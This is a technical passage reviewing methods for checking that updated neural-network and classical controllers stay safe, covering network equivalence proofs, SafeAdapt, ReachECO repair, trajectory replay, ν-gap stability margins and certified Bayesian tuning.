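Even with these methods, deciding ε-equivalence is coNP-complete, so its worst case is as hard as that of ordinary network verification. The advantage of tracking the difference may also shrink as the two networks' weights diverge, so the method suits a pruned or lightly retrained candidate better than one trained from scratch. Large networks can also take a long time to compare. *Certified Neural Approximations of Nonlinear Dynamics* (2025) used ordinary linear bounds to prove that a compressed network stays within 0.6 of a five-layer original with 1,024 neurons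 per layer, and the computation took more than 89 hours.

Many controllers choose from a list of actions by giving each a score and taking the highest. For these, a small $\varepsilon$ may be no comfort. If "hold course" scores 1.00 and "turn left" scores 0.99, moving each score by 0.01 can change the action. Teuber and colleagues found that difference bounds do not help to prove that two networks always pick the same action, and even slow the proof down. Their remedy is to require agreement only where the current network is confident. A network of this kind turns its scores $z_i$ into probabilities $p_i = e^{z_i} / \sum_j e^{z_j}$. If the chosen action has probability at least $\delta$, every other action has at most $1 - \delta$, and therefore

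$$z_i - z_j \ge \ln\frac{\delta}{1 - \delta}.$$

At $\delta = 0.9$ the highest score leads the next by at least $\ln 9 \approx 2.2$, so the action cannot change if every score moves by less than 1.1. On pruned networks for sorting particle data at CERN, VeryDiff proved 77 agreements of this kind and α,β-CROWN proved 18. Exempting low-confidence inputs is a problem for a controller, though, because a network tends to be least confident near the boundary between two actions, where a retrained candidate is most likely to differ. The two braking rules that start at 45 m and 35 m have a fatal disagreement, and it occurs only near that boundary.

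A related question is whether two nearby inputs to a single network can produce different decisions. This matters in a closed loop because the candidate and the current controller soon stop receiving the same measurements. *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs* (Athavale, Teuber and colleagues, 2026) adapts the difference-tracking method to this question. Earlier tools could handle networks of about 15 neurons when the question covered all confident predictions at once. The new method handles a network with 500 neurons, or one with six layers of 50.

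### Reusing an earlier proof

Incremental verification checks the changed network against the original safety property and tries to save work by reusing the old proof. A branch-and-bound proof is a tree of cases, and at each leaf the verifier's bound was tight enough to prove the property. For the candidate, the tool can start from those leaves, recompute the bounds with the new weights, and split a case further if its bound now fails. Because the tool checks every leaf again, an old tree that suits the new network poorly can slow the check but cannot cause a false acceptance.

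The saving from this alone is modest. For a tree with 1,000 leaves and two branches at each split, starting from scratch with the same splits takes 1,999 bound computations. Starting from the leaves takes 1,000, because it skips the 999 cases above them. The rest of the gain has to come from not searching for good splits again, or from reusing the bounds. *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts* (2026) describes earlier tools of both kinds. IVAN reuses successful splits on related networks, and FANC transfers bounds to certify several approximate versions of one network. The paper's method is for a network that stays fixed while the property or the range of inputs changes. It stores combinations of cases that the verifier has ruled out and gives conditions under which they remain ruled out in the next query.

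In a closed loop, an old proof is easier to reuse if it relies on an invariant set rather than a chain of reachable sets. One changed action at the first decision shifts every later reachable set. With an invariant set, engineers can keep the old set and check only that the candidate never leaves it within one control period. If that check fails, the candidate may still be safe inside another invariant set, so engineers have to look for one before rejecting the candidate.

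### Small changes in output, large changes in motion

ε-equivalence compares the controllers in the same state, but after the first different action the two closed loops are in different states. Call these $x_k$ under the current controller and $x'_k$ under the candidate. The actions at that moment differ by

$$C'(x'_k) - C(x_k) = \big[C'(x'_k) - C(x'_k)\big] + \big[C(x'_k) - C(x_k)\big].$$

Only the first bracket is smaller than $\varepsilon$. The second is the current controller's reaction to being in a different state, and it can grow as the trajectories separate. The plant may then magnify the combined difference. If the loop halves any deviation between one decision and the next, a fresh error of $\varepsilon$ at every decision adds up to less than $2\varepsilon$. With the same errors, the total can reach about $138{,}000\varepsilon$ after 100 decisions if the loop enlarges deviations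 by 10% each time.

*Neural Network-assisted Interval Reachability for Systems with Control Barrier Function-Based Safe Controllers* (Ajeyemi, Jafarpour and Dall'Anese, 2025) proves a bound of this kind for continuous time. The bound stays small when nearby trajectories approach each other and can grow exponentially when they separate. The output error has to be small throughout a region that contains both trajectories, including places the old controller never visited. *Verifying Closed-Loop Contractivity of Learning-Based Controllers via Partitioning* (Davydov, 2025) gives a way to check that trajectories approach each other when the controller is a neural network.

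Developers often have only a small average error on states recorded under the old controller, which is weaker than a bound over a region and doesn't ensure small errors in operation. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) constructs problems in which a learner copies an expert from recordings alone, without knowing the plant's dynamics. In these problems, any smooth, deterministic copy makes errors in operation that exceed its error on the expert's data by a factor that grows exponentially with the number of steps. This happens even though the plant recovers quickly from disturbances, both by itself and under the expert.

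The proof uses two possible plants, each with its own expert. The learner cannot tell from the recordings which plant is the real one, and each expert would destabilise the other's plant. Doing nothing would be stable on both, but would not match the recorded actions. Whatever the learner chooses, small errors compound on at least one of the plants. In a simulation of such a system, random commands gave larger errors at first than an ordinary copied controller but did better in the long run.

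The result has exceptions. Copying works if the recorded states are spread widely enough, and a copy that commits to several actions before measuring again can avoid the bound. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) studies both exceptions. In an acceptance test, a candidate's close fit to old recordings is no evidence that it will follow the old trajectories.

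Safety can change even when the trajectories stay close. Suppose a car closes on another at 20 m/s and starts to brake at a gap of 40.5 m. Braking at 5 m/s², it stops half a metre short. A candidate controller that brakes at 4.9 m/s² needs 40.8 m and hits the other car at about 1.8 m/s, although the outputs differ by only 2% and the stopping distances by less than a metre. An acceptance test meant to preserve safety therefore has to address safety directly, which the next three methods do in different ways.

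### Clipping each update into a safe box of weights

A network that learns a new task often loses an old one, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. A common defence is elastic weight consolidation, which James Kirkpatrick and colleagues proposed in 2017. It adds a penalty to the training objective for moving weights that mattered to the old task:

$$\frac{\lambda}{2} \sum_i F_i\,(\theta_i - \theta_i^{\text{old}})^2.$$

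Here $\theta_i$ is a weight, $F_i$ estimates how strongly the old behaviour depends on it, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty acts like a spring. If the new task pulls on a weight with constant force $g$, the weight settles $g/(\lambda F_i)$ away from its old value, so a large enough force can move it any distance. The formula does not account for the point at which the controller becomes unsafe.

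Anisimov, Belardinelli and Wicker (2026), in *SAFEADAPT*, replace the spring with a wall. Their method, SafeAdapt, starts from a controller that is safe on the old task and a function that labels an action unsafe in a given state if it could lead to an unsafe state at the next step. A state is critical if it has at least one unsafe action. The method then looks for a box of weights,

$$\theta_i^{\text{old}} - \alpha_i \le \theta_i \le \theta_i^{\text{old}} + \alpha_i \quad \text{for every } i,$$

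in which every controller picks a safe action in every critical state. Any standard learning algorithm can then train on the new task. After each step, SafeAdapt clips every weight that has left the box back to the nearest edge.

The method certifies the box using interval arithmetic, with each weight treated as a range. For example, multiplying a weight between 1.9 and 2.1 by an input of 3 gives a product between 5.7 and 6.3. An optimiser adjusts the widths $\alpha_i$ to make the box as large as it can while the bounds still prove safety. The technique comes from *Provably Safe Model Updates* (2025), which applied it to continual learning and to fine-tuning large pretrained models.

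The optimiser needs a smooth measure of safety, and "the most probable action is safe" is not smooth. SafeAdapt uses the total probability $P$ that the controller gives to safe actions. Suppose a state has $k$ of them. The most probable safe action has at least the average probability, $P/k$. Any single unsafe action has at most what remains, $1 - P$. The most probable action is therefore certain to be safe if

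$$\frac{P}{k} > 1 - P, \quad\text{which rearranges to}\quad P > \frac{k}{1 + k}.$$

With one safe action the threshold is 1/2, and with three it is 3/4. No lower threshold on $P$ alone would work, because $k$ safe actions and one unsafe action could tie, each with probability $1/(1+k)$. Anisimov and colleagues use the largest $k$ found in any critical state, so that one threshold covers them all. With four possible actions, $k$ can be as high as 3, and the threshold is then 3/4 even for states where 1/2 would be enough.

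The test is sound but strict. If the one safe action has probability 0.25 and four unsafe ones have 0.1875 each, the controller picks the safe action even though $P$ is far below 1/2. Below the threshold, a higher $P$ is not always better. If two safe actions have probabilities 0.45 and 0.15 and an unsafe one has 0.40, the choice is safe and $P$ is 0.60. If these probabilities change to 0.38, 0.23 and 0.39, $P$ rises to 0.61 but the choice becomes unsafe. The method requires $P$ to meet the threshold because a learner that only tried to increase $P$ could make a safe controller unsafe.

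Anisimov and colleagues tested SafeAdapt on Frozen Lake, a grid on which an agent has to reach a goal without falling through holes in the ice. They trained a controller on one layout, retrained it on a layout with the holes in different places, and then tested it on the first layout. The table gives averages over ten training runs on a 4 × 4 grid.

| Training on the new layout | Old layout: critical states with a safe choice | Old layout: safe trajectories | Old layout: reward | New layout: success |
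|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% | 1.00 | 0% |
| Plain retraining | 88% | 10% | 0.00 | 100% |
| Elastic weight consolidation | 94% | 60% | 0.30 | 100% |
| SafeAdapt | 100% | 100% | 0.90 | 100% |

Plain retraining left the controller safe in 88% of critical states but on only 10% of trajectories. One unsafe choice along the agent's route makes the whole trajectory unsafe, so a high average over states is a poor guide to safety over whole trajectories. Ten runs on a tiny grid are weak evidence of how often elastic weight consolidation fails elsewhere. SafeAdapt's 100% follows from the proof and does not depend on these runs.

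In a second test, the agent had to collect good apples and avoid poisoned ones. It ate no poisoned apples on the old layout, whichever method was used. However, plain retraining and elastic weight consolidation both left unsafe choices in about 7% of critical states, and the test trajectories did not happen to visit those states. SafeAdapt left no unsafe choices in critical states, but its box did not preserve reward on the old layout, which fell from 1.96 to 0.91, exactly as with plain retraining.

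Clipping keeps the weights in the box whatever the new data contain, so one proof covers every controller the learner can produce. The proof relies on strong assumptions. There must be finitely many states and actions, and the list of unsafe actions must be complete. The deployed controller must always take its most probable action, which rules out random exploration. The proof also covers only the old task, so it does not show that the agent avoids the holes in the new layout.

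The labels cover only one step ahead, which suits a grid better than a car. SafeAdapt assumes that every critical state has a safe action. An agent next to a hole can step away, but a car 1 m from another and closing at 8 m/s has no safe action left. To use SafeAdapt on the car, engineers would have to divide gaps and speeds into a finite grid and label every action that enters a losing state as unsafe, which requires knowing the losing states beforehand. The box is also not guaranteed to contain a controller that is good at either task. On an 8 × 8 lake, SafeAdapt stayed perfectly safe on the old layout but did slightly worse on the new one. Interval bounds loosen as networks get deeper, which shrinks the certified box and leaves less room to learn.

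### Patching the cells where a proof fails

A failed safety proof helps locate the problem, but retraining makes poor use of that information because it changes the controller everywhere. In *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers*, Kresse, Vertovec and colleagues (2026) use the failed proof to work out which actions to change, and they leave the rest alone. Their method, ReachECO, is named after the "engineering change orders" that chip designers use to correct a finished circuit.

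ReachECO needs a controller that divides the state space into finitely many box-shaped cells and takes one fixed action in each. The experiments use networks that can be trained with ordinary gradient methods and then converted exactly into a digital circuit with this structure. A verifier can then look up the action for each cell instead of approximating the network's output, so it only has to bound the motion of the plant.

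The repair alternates between a forward and a backward search. The forward search computes reachable sets until one touches an unsafe state. ReachECO then tries other actions in the cell where this happened. If none works, it goes back one decision and looks for an action that stays safe for two steps, then back another for three, and so on.

For the car that brakes at 35 m while closing at 20 m/s, with ten decisions per second, the last chance to brake in time comes about 28 decisions before the forward search fails. Trying 11 possible actions at each of those decisions would produce more than $10^{29}$ sequences. ReachECO therefore records regions that it has proved to be losing, so that later searches can reject any action that leads into one without following it to the collision.

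Repairs for different failures may require different actions in the same cell. A constraint solver looks for one action per cell that satisfies all the repairs and stays close to the original controller. If none exists, the search goes further back. After each repair, the forward search resumes from the earliest step that the change could affect. Kresse and colleagues prove that any controller ReachECO returns is safe for the modelled plant over the period checked, or for all time if the reachable sets stop growing. They also prove that the procedure always ends, though possibly with the result "unknown".

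The finished patch adds a correction in the listed cells and zero everywhere else, so engineers have a complete list of the states in which the controller's action has changed. A trajectory that avoids those cells is unchanged, but one that enters them may differ from then on, even in unpatched cells, because the correction may have moved it to a different state.

Kresse and colleagues tested the method on a cruise control following a car that drives at constant speed, with gaps of up to 100 m and every closing speed in the model's range. The starting states covered about 96% of those from which braking could still prevent a collision. ReachECO repaired all five controllers and proved each safe for all time. The average reward rose from 2,434 to 3,861.

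For comparison, they combined two existing verifiers, BBReach and NCubeV, with fine-tuning on the failures the verifier found. They also tried REASSURE, which adds a local patch to an ordinary network, and STLGym, which retrains with a reward for meeting the safety requirement. Some methods received the exact losing states, while others received only the definition of a collision.

| Method | Information supplied | Safety proved | Time | Actions changed |
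|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReachECO | Losing states | Yes | 2 s | 8.2% |
| BBReach and fine-tuning | Losing states | Yes | 25 s | 96.9% |
| NCubeV and fine-tuning | Losing states | Yes | 1,760 s | 47.8% |
| NCubeV and REASSURE | Losing states | Not checkable | 88 s | 1.2% |
| ReachECO, trying only full braking | Collisions only | Yes | 19 s | 12.6% |
| STLGym | Collisions only | No | 47 s | 41.4% |

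The two rows for BBReach and ReachECO with known losing states are the fairest comparison, because they concern the same type of controller. Both ended with a safety proof, so a test that checks only safety would accept either. But fine-tuning changed nearly every action, so engineers would need to recheck any other property they had established for the old controller. The NCubeV and STLGym rows concern ordinary networks, which were different controllers to begin with. REASSURE made the smallest change, partly because its network was already safer, but NCubeV could not verify the patched network in the closed loop.

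Information about the losing states made repair much faster. With gaps of up to 30 m, repair took an average of 163 seconds when ReachECO did not record losing regions, 29 seconds when it did, and 3 seconds when it had the exact boundary from the start.

No tool in the 2025 competition could prove the full version of the spacecraft docking problem. ReachECO certified three docking controllers all the way to the dock, from a larger starting region than the competition's, in between 15 and 65 minutes. One controller needed no changes, and another needed changes in 5 cells. The third, which had failed in about a quarter of simulated runs from the starting region, needed changes in 3,309 cells, less than 0.001% of its total. These three controllers are easier to verify than the competition's network, which remains unproved, because they hold one action throughout each cell.

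In the Car2D case, a simulated car has to steer past two obstacles. The original controller completed 1,000 simulated runs without a collision, but the proof failed, with a possible collision after three time steps. ReachECO changed the steering in 39 cells, and the repaired controller passed. The whole process took 42 seconds.

The clean runs are consistent with the failed proof. By the rule of three, 1,000 clean runs support a failure rate below about 0.3%, so a rare collision is still possible, and some of the repaired cells lie in places that the simulated car almost never visited. But the verifier's enclosures are larger than the true reachable sets, so the collision may exist only in the approximation. Kresse and colleagues leave both explanations open. If the danger was real, the patch removed it. Otherwise, the patch changed some safe behaviour to obtain a proof, which seems acceptable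 given that only 39 cells were involved.

The method has so far been tested on only three problems, all with few state variables, and the calculations that bound the plant's motion are specific to each. Controllers that start out very unsafe may need many patches. The method does not work on an ordinary neural network with continuous outputs, so engineers who want this kind of repair would have to choose a suitable type of controller before training.

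### Replaying recorded successes exactly

Methods that prove a property for every state need a model simple enough to analyse. For a walking robot with dozens of joints, engineers may have only a simulator and a set of recorded runs that went well, but they can still require the candidate controller to reproduce those runs.

In *Sequential Recovery Updates for Learned Controllers under Successful-Trajectory Preservation*, Li, Liu and Zhao (2026) apply this test to simulated humanoids that have to recover from pushes. They never retrain the original controller. Each update adds a recovery skill, which supplies a correction for about 0.4 seconds, and an entry rule, which uses the robot's observations to determine when the skill takes over. Even with the old network frozen, an update can change the robot's behaviour if the new entry rule fires in a situation that the old controller handled well.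 They therefore fit each rule to reject every state on a stored set of successful trajectories.

To pass the admission test, the candidate controller must then recover without help from the failures it was trained on and replay every protected trajectory exactly. It fails if it departs from any protected trajectory, even if the run still succeeds.

We can show by induction why exclusion works. Both controllers start from the same state in a deterministic simulator. If they are in the same state at step $t$, including their internal memory, the old parts produce the same output. That state lies on a protected trajectory, so the new entry rule is false and the new skill contributes nothing. Both controllers therefore take the same action and reach the same state at step $t + 1$, so they agree to the end of the run.

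Li and colleagues studied four motions, two on each of two humanoids. They updated the controller for each motion twice and tested it with 48 pushes not used in training. The original controllers recovered from 60 of the 192 pushes and the final ones from 122, including all of the original 60. One controller failed on one of those 60 after its first update but recovered from it again after the second. That failure broke their rule of allowing no harmed cases, which they later relaxed to allow two. When they repeated one of the experiments twice, both repetitions stopped after a single update. The test pushes were small variations on those used in training, so the totals describe a narrow range of conditions.

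They also measured how requiring exact preservation affects recovery. Without the stored trajectories as a constraint, the same skills recovered from 33 test pushes that they failed on with the constraint, but lost 11 others, a net gain of 22. However, 46 of the 83 protected trajectories changed. Eight of those no longer finished successfully, and the other 38 succeeded in a different way, which exact replay also rejects. Keeping only the necessary trajectories as constraints recovered none of the 33, because the new skill never tried to act on the ones that were dropped.

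Preserving recorded trajectories proves nothing about states outside them. For example, suppose a cruise control starts to brake at 45 m, and the recordings cover approaches at up to 18.7 m/s. A candidate that always starts to brake at 35 m avoids a collision in every recorded situation, so a test that checks only for collisions would accept it. A test that requires exact replay of the recordings would reject it, because the car slows down later than before. But exact replay would accept a candidate that brakes at 45 m below 19 m/s and at 35 m above, even though it crashes at 20 m/s, because no recording is that fast.

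The induction also holds only if the starting states are identical and the plant responds identically each time. A simulator can meet both conditions, but Li and colleagues had to run their exact checks on the same computing hardware as the controller, since a different processor rounds numbers differently. A physical robot never starts twice from exactly the same state, and its sensors and joints add noise at every step, so exact replay on the robot is impossible. A test there has to allow some tolerance, which again leaves open whether a small difference will stay small.

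## How far behaviour can move when the controller moves

Exact replay is impossible on a physical robot, so engineers need to know how much a small difference between two controllers can change the behaviour of the loop. For linear systems, they can use control theory to compare the distance between the controllers with a stability margin, which measures how far the current loop is from instability. If the distance is smaller than the margin, the loop will also be stable with the new controller. Reinforcement learning has a looser counterpart, a bound on how much average reward an update can lose.

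### A margin and a distance on the same scale

A system is linear if its response to two inputs together is the sum of its responses to each. If the input to a linear system with fixed properties is a steady sine wave, the output is a sine wave of the same frequency but with a different size and timing. We can write both changes as a single complex number, called $C(\omega)$ for the controller and $P(\omega)$ for the plant at frequency $\omega$. One trip around the feedback loop multiplies a wave by $-P(\omega)C(\omega)$. If that product equals 1, the wave sustains itself and the loop is on the edge of instability.

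The generalised stability margin $b(P,C)$ comes from a thought experiment. Add small disturbances to the controller's measurement and to its command, and record how strongly they appear in the plant's input and output. The margin is 1 divided by the largest amplification at any frequency, so a loop with a margin of 0.4 amplifies no disturbance by more than 2.5 times. An unstable loop has a margin of 0, and no loop has a margin above 1. For a stable loop with one measurement and one command,

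$$b(P,C) = \min_\omega \frac{|1 + P(\omega)C(\omega)|}{\sqrt{1+|P(\omega)|^2}\,\sqrt{1+|C(\omega)|^2}}.$$

The distance is the ν-gap, which Glenn Vinnicombe introduced in the 1990s. It measures how differently two controllers can act inside a feedback loop:

$$\delta(C,C') = \max_\omega \frac{|C(\omega)-C'(\omega)|}{\sqrt{1+|C(\omega)|^2}\,\sqrt{1+|C'(\omega)|^2}}.$$

This formula applies only if the two controllers meet a "winding-number condition" that accounts for their unstable modes. If they do not, $\delta$ is 1 by definition.

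Suppose a car's speed controller commands an acceleration of $k$ times the speed error, and the plant turns acceleration into speed. Raising $k$ from 1 to 2 lowers the margin from 0.71 to 0.45. The loop also tolerates less delay, as the delay that would destabilise it falls from 1.6 seconds to 0.8 seconds. The distance between these two controllers is 0.32. Raising $k$ from 10 to 20 is a distance of only 0.05, because both controllers react very strongly, but the margin at $k = 10$ is also small, at 0.10.

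Vinnicombe proved that if $C$ is stable on the plant $P$ and $\delta(C,C') < b(P,C)$, then $C'$ is stable on $P$ as well, with a margin of at least

$$\arcsin b(P,C') \ge \arcsin b(P,C) - \arcsin \delta(C,C').$$

*Data-Driven Estimation of Vinnicombe metric* (Guerrero, Sandberg and Rojas, 2026) describes the ν-gap as a distance on a sphere, which explains the arcsines. When the complex plane is wrapped around a sphere of diameter 1, the formula for $\delta$ gives, at each frequency, the length of the straight line through the sphere from $C(\omega)$ to $C'(\omega)$. The formula for $b$ gives the length of the line from $C(\omega)$ to $-1/P(\omega)$, the value that would put the loop on the edge of instability. The arcsine converts each length into a distance along the surface. If $-1/P(\omega)$ is 24° from $C(\omega)$ and the controller moves by 6°, at least 18° must remain.

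The threshold cannot be relaxed without further information. Guerrero and colleagues state the result for a change of plant: if the distance between two plants exceeds some value, there is a controller that has a margin above that value on the old plant but fails on the new one. The formula for $b$ is symmetric in plant and controller, so the same is true of a change of controller.

Both $b$ and $\delta$ depend on the units used, such as km/h or m/s for speed. *Controller certification*, a dissertation from the University of California San Diego, therefore looks for scalings that make the margin as large as possible and the distance as small as possible.

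### Spending the margin

Suppose the current loop has a margin of 0.4 and the candidate is at a distance of 0.1. Then $\arcsin 0.4 \approx 23.6°$ and $\arcsin 0.1 \approx 5.7°$, which leaves 17.8° and a guaranteed margin of $\sin 17.8° \approx 0.31$. If engineers adopt this candidate and make another update of the same size without measuring the new margin, they have to start the next calculation from 0.31.

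Vinnicombe's theory also limits how far the loop's response can move. If $T$ stands for the response to the disturbances in the thought experiment, then

$$\|T(P,C) - T(P,C')\| \le \frac{\delta(C,C')}{b(P,C)\,b(P,C')}.$$

The table shows both results applied to four updates of size 0.1. The last column gives an upper bound on the difference between the old and new responses to any disturbance of size 1.

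| Updates since the last measurement | Guaranteed margin | Largest change in response from this update |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.40 | – |
| 1 | 0.31 | 0.8 |
| 2 | 0.21 | 1.6 |
| 3 | 0.11 | 4.3 |
| 4 | 0.01 | 83 |

A fifth update would have no guarantee. The same change of controller can therefore have a mild effect on a robust loop and a drastic one on a fragile loop, so a fixed limit on the size of updates is a poor safeguard. The calculated margins are worst cases, and the real margin may hardly have changed. If a measurement after the first update gives a margin of 0.38, the calculation restarts from that value.

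Wear in the plant also reduces this margin, and it happens without anyone approving it. *Probabilistic Robustness in the Gap Metric* (Renganathan, 2025) gives a simpler bound for changes in the plant, measured in a closely related metric. The new margin is at least the old margin minus the distance the plant has moved. A worn actuator that moves the plant by 0.1 can therefore reduce the margin by about as much as a controller update of 0.1.

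The theorem compares two loops, each with a fixed controller. It does not cover the switch from one controller to the other, and rapid switching between two stable controllers can make a loop unstable. A good margin also does not prevent a collision, because a stable loop can still overshoot.

### Safe changes when the plant is only roughly known

Engineers can calculate $\delta$ exactly because they have both controllers. The margin is harder to obtain because it depends on the real plant. A model fitted while the current controller is running may describe that loop well but be badly wrong about the loop with a different controller.

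Lecchini, Lanzon and Anderson (2006), in *A model reference approach to safe controller changes in iterative identification*, give a test that allows for this. Write $P_0$ for the model, and $b_\omega$ and $\delta_\omega$ for the margin and the distance at one frequency. Let $\mu$ be an upper limit on the error between the real and modelled loops under the current controller, as a fraction of the modelled margin. Let $\lambda$ be the fraction of that margin the engineers are willing to lose. A candidate $C'$ that stabilises the model is a "safe controller change" if, at every frequency,

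$$\delta_\omega(C,C') \le (\lambda - \mu)\,b_\omega(P_0,C),$$

and its margin on the real plant is then at least $(1-\lambda)\,b_\omega(P_0,C)$.

The proof only requires subtracting two losses from the modelled margin. Modelling error may make the current controller's real margin smaller than the modelled one by a fraction $\mu$. Changing the controller can take away a further $\lambda - \mu$, which leaves a fraction $1 - \lambda$ of the modelled margin.

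For example, if the modelled margin is 0.4 and engineers accept a 50% loss, the guaranteed margin is 0.2. With a modelling error of 10% of the modelled margin, the candidate may be up to 0.16 away from the current controller. With an error of 30%, it may be only up to 0.08 away, and with an error of 50% no change is allowed. The allowed loss has to exceed the modelling error for any change to be possible, because the error also counts against the allowed loss. This condition is harder to meet when the current controller is fragile, since the same absolute error is then a larger fraction of the margin.

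A large redesign usually fails the test. Lecchini and colleagues then aim for an intermediate target. If $T_0$ is the modelled loop's response under the current controller and $T_*$ is the response they eventually want, the intermediate target is

$$T_1 = \beta\,T_* + (1-\beta)\,T_0,$$

with $\beta$ small enough for the resulting controller to pass. In general $\beta$ may vary with frequency. They blend the responses because some controller always achieves the blend exactly on the model. Averaging the settings of two stable controllers has no such guarantee and can produce an unstable one.

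In *Safe adaptive controller changes based on reference model adjustments*, Lecchini, Lanzon and Anderson repeat this step until the test allows no further movement towards the target. They then fit a new model to the plant as it runs under the latest controller, and continue from there.

The 2006 paper simulates a controller change meant to make the loop respond faster. The model was simpler than the plant, and its error at high frequencies was almost 30% of the margin. With a 50% loss allowed, the desired controller failed the test, but an intermediate one passed. On the real plant, the intermediate controller kept the guaranteed margin and brought the loop closer to the target, which the method had not guaranteed.

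Guaranteeing that a change would be an improvement took a much more accurate model of the plant than guaranteeing only that it was safe. In their second simulation, Lecchini and colleagues had to keep the modelling error to about 0.5% of the margin at high frequencies. A simplification made this limit stricter than necessary, but even without it the error would have had to stay within 3%.

The test's weak point is its assumption that $\mu$, the upper limit on the difference between the real and modelled loops, is known. If $\mu$ is too low, the guarantee fails even though every calculation is correct.

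### Certifying 74 controllers with 31 experiments

Engineers sometimes have many candidate controllers for one plant. A jet engine has limits on temperature, pressure and other quantities, and its controller may change its settings depending on which limits are active. If four of 20 limits are active at a time, there are 4,845 combinations, and testing a controller for each one on a real engine would be very expensive.

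*Controller Certification* (Park and Bitmead, 2005) uses the ν-gap to reduce the number of tests. The method calculates the ν-gap between every pair of candidate controllers and each candidate's margin on a model of the plant. It then picks the candidate that should certify the most others and measures that candidate's margin in an experiment on the real plant. Every controller close enough to that candidate is certified by Vinnicombe's theorem, without a test of its own. The procedure repeats with the remaining controllers.

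Park and Bitmead tried this on 74 candidates that were all stable on the model. The plant was a known formula, so each experiment was a calculation. The model predicted that the first candidate chosen would certify 34 others, but its true margin was enough to certify only 21. After 31 experiments, the method had certified 60 controllers and rejected 14. The first two experiments certified most of the 60.

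A controller that is too far from a tested one may still be stable, so the method can reject it only after testing it. Rejecting controllers took 14 of the 31 experiments, while the other 17 were enough to certify the remaining 60 controllers. The rejected controllers were unstable on the plant, so on a real engine those 14 experiments would have meant running an unstable loop. Engineers would probably prefer to discard doubtful candidates without testing them.

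When the method required a margin above 0.3 instead of just stability, it needed only 7 experiments and certified 27 controllers. It never tried the other 47 because their margins on the model were 0.3 or less. Some of them may have been wrongly rejected, since the model's margins could be off by up to 0.19 in this example.

The same idea can cover a continuous range of settings. A successful test of one controller also certifies those in a region around it, and Park and Bitmead argue that finitely many such regions can cover a bounded range if every controller in it is stable with some margin. A learning algorithm that only adjusts settings inside the covered range would then need no new stability test for each adjustment, as long as the plant stays the same.

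### Why a chain of small changes needs care

Two controllers can respond almost identically to sine waves although one of them has a command that grows on its own. The winding-number condition is there to catch such pairs. Consider three controllers that compute their command $u$ from the error $e$:

$$C_1: \dot u = -2u + e, \qquad C_2: \dot u = e, \qquad C_3: \dot u = 2u + e.$$

Under $C_1$ the effect of an old error fades, under $C_2$ errors add up, and under $C_3$ the command grows unless feedback holds it down. Without the condition, the formula for $\delta$ gives 0.89 for $C_1$ and $C_2$, 0.89 for $C_2$ and $C_3$, and 0.80 for $C_1$ and $C_3$, so the two most different controllers appear to be the closest.

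Suppose the plant's output is one tenth of the command. $C_1$ then has a margin of 0.93, while $C_3$ is unstable because the feedback contributes only $-0.1u$ against a growth of $2u$. The formula alone would still allow $C_3$ as a replacement, since 0.80 is less than 0.93.

The condition follows a curve computed from the two controllers' frequency responses, counts how often it circles zero, and compares the count with the number of unstable modes. For controllers of the form $\dot u = -au + ke$, it simplifies to

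$$a\,a' + k\,k' > 0,$$

which means that the arrows $(a,k)$ and $(a',k')$ are less than 90° apart. The arrows here are $(2,1)$, $(0,1)$ and $(-2,1)$. Neighbouring arrows are 63° apart and pass. The outer two are 127° apart, so they fail, and the distance between $C_1$ and $C_3$ is 1.

The condition is therefore not transitive, as Park and Bitmead point out. It can hold between $C_1$ and $C_2$ and between $C_2$ and $C_3$ but fail between $C_1$ and $C_3$. This cannot happen if the two steps add up to less than 1 in the ν-gap, because the triangle inequality then puts $C_1$ and $C_3$ less than 1 apart, so they meet the condition. Over a long series of updates, with a fresh measurement after each, every step may be sound while the latest controller ends up at a distance of 1 from the original.

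Engineers who keep the original controller in reserve would have to test it again before relying on it if the plant has aged since the last test. The old measurement would be out of date, and a good margin for the latest controller implies nothing about the margin of the original.

Non-transitivity can also reduce the number of experiments needed. If two candidates are at a distance of 1, testing one cannot certify the other, but a single experiment on a third controller between them may certify both if that controller's margin is large enough.

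*Not all Vinnicombe metric neighbourhoods are homotopically connected* (Anderson and Brinsmead, 2002) proves that two systems can be close in the ν-gap even when no continuous path between them stays close to the starting point. A gradual change may therefore require intermediate controllers that are further from the current controller than the final one is. The test for safe controller changes requires each candidate to stabilise the model and limits its distance from the current controller. Together, these conditions ensure that the winding-number condition holds at every step.

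### Making every proposed tuning meet a margin

The distance bounds depend on the current controller's margin. Another approach checks every candidate from scratch against a model, so that the margin does not shrink from one update to the next. *SC-BO* (Manzoni and Lovera, 2026) builds this check into Bayesian optimisation, which tunes a controller in few trials by fitting a statistical model to the scores of the settings tried so far and using it to propose the next ones.

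Existing "safe" versions of Bayesian optimisation estimate from earlier trials which settings are safe, but these estimates do not certify stability. Manzoni and Lovera's method, stability-certified Bayesian optimisation, first checks each proposed controller against a simple linear model of the plant. If the controller fails, the method replaces it with a nearby one that passes and runs only the replacement. It also gives the failed controller an artificially bad score so that the optimiser does not keep returning to it.

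The requirement is a disk margin, which is a different measure from $b$. The control loop must stay stable under every combination of changes, up to a given size, in the strength and timing of the plant's response. At the size Manzoni and Lovera chose, the plant may respond about 43% more strongly or 30% more weakly than the model, or shift a wave's timing by up to 20° of its cycle. They chose this size to cover the differences they had found between the simple model and a more detailed one.

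The paper tunes the nine numbers in a simulated quadrotor's roll controller, using the detailed model to score each trial. The table compares its method with two safe-optimisation methods, SafeOpt and GoSafeOpt, over five runs of up to 200 trials each. A lower cost is better.

| Method | Best cost | Trials failing the margin requirement | Trials exceeding the roll-rate limit | Time per trial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
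| Stability-certified | 5.4 | 0 | 0 | 15.6 s |
| GoSafeOpt | 7.0 | 198 | 6.5 | 1.3 s |
| SafeOpt | 9.9 | 42 | 1 | 0.7 s |

The 198 failures were failures to meet the margin requirement, and a controller that fails it may still be stable. The competing methods were not set up to meet that requirement. They were set up to keep within the limit on roll rate, which GoSafeOpt exceeded in only 3% of trials. The zero in the first row follows from the method's design, which allows it to run only certified controllers. The more informative result is that it found better controllers despite this restriction. Most of the extra time came from general-purpose modelling software, and the optimisation solver needed only 0.02 seconds.

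The certificate's reliability depends on the accuracy of the simple model. When Manzoni and Lovera repeated the check with ten other versions of the model that were plausible given the identification data, 6% of the results for previously certified controllers changed from pass to fail. They have not yet tried the method on a real quadrotor.

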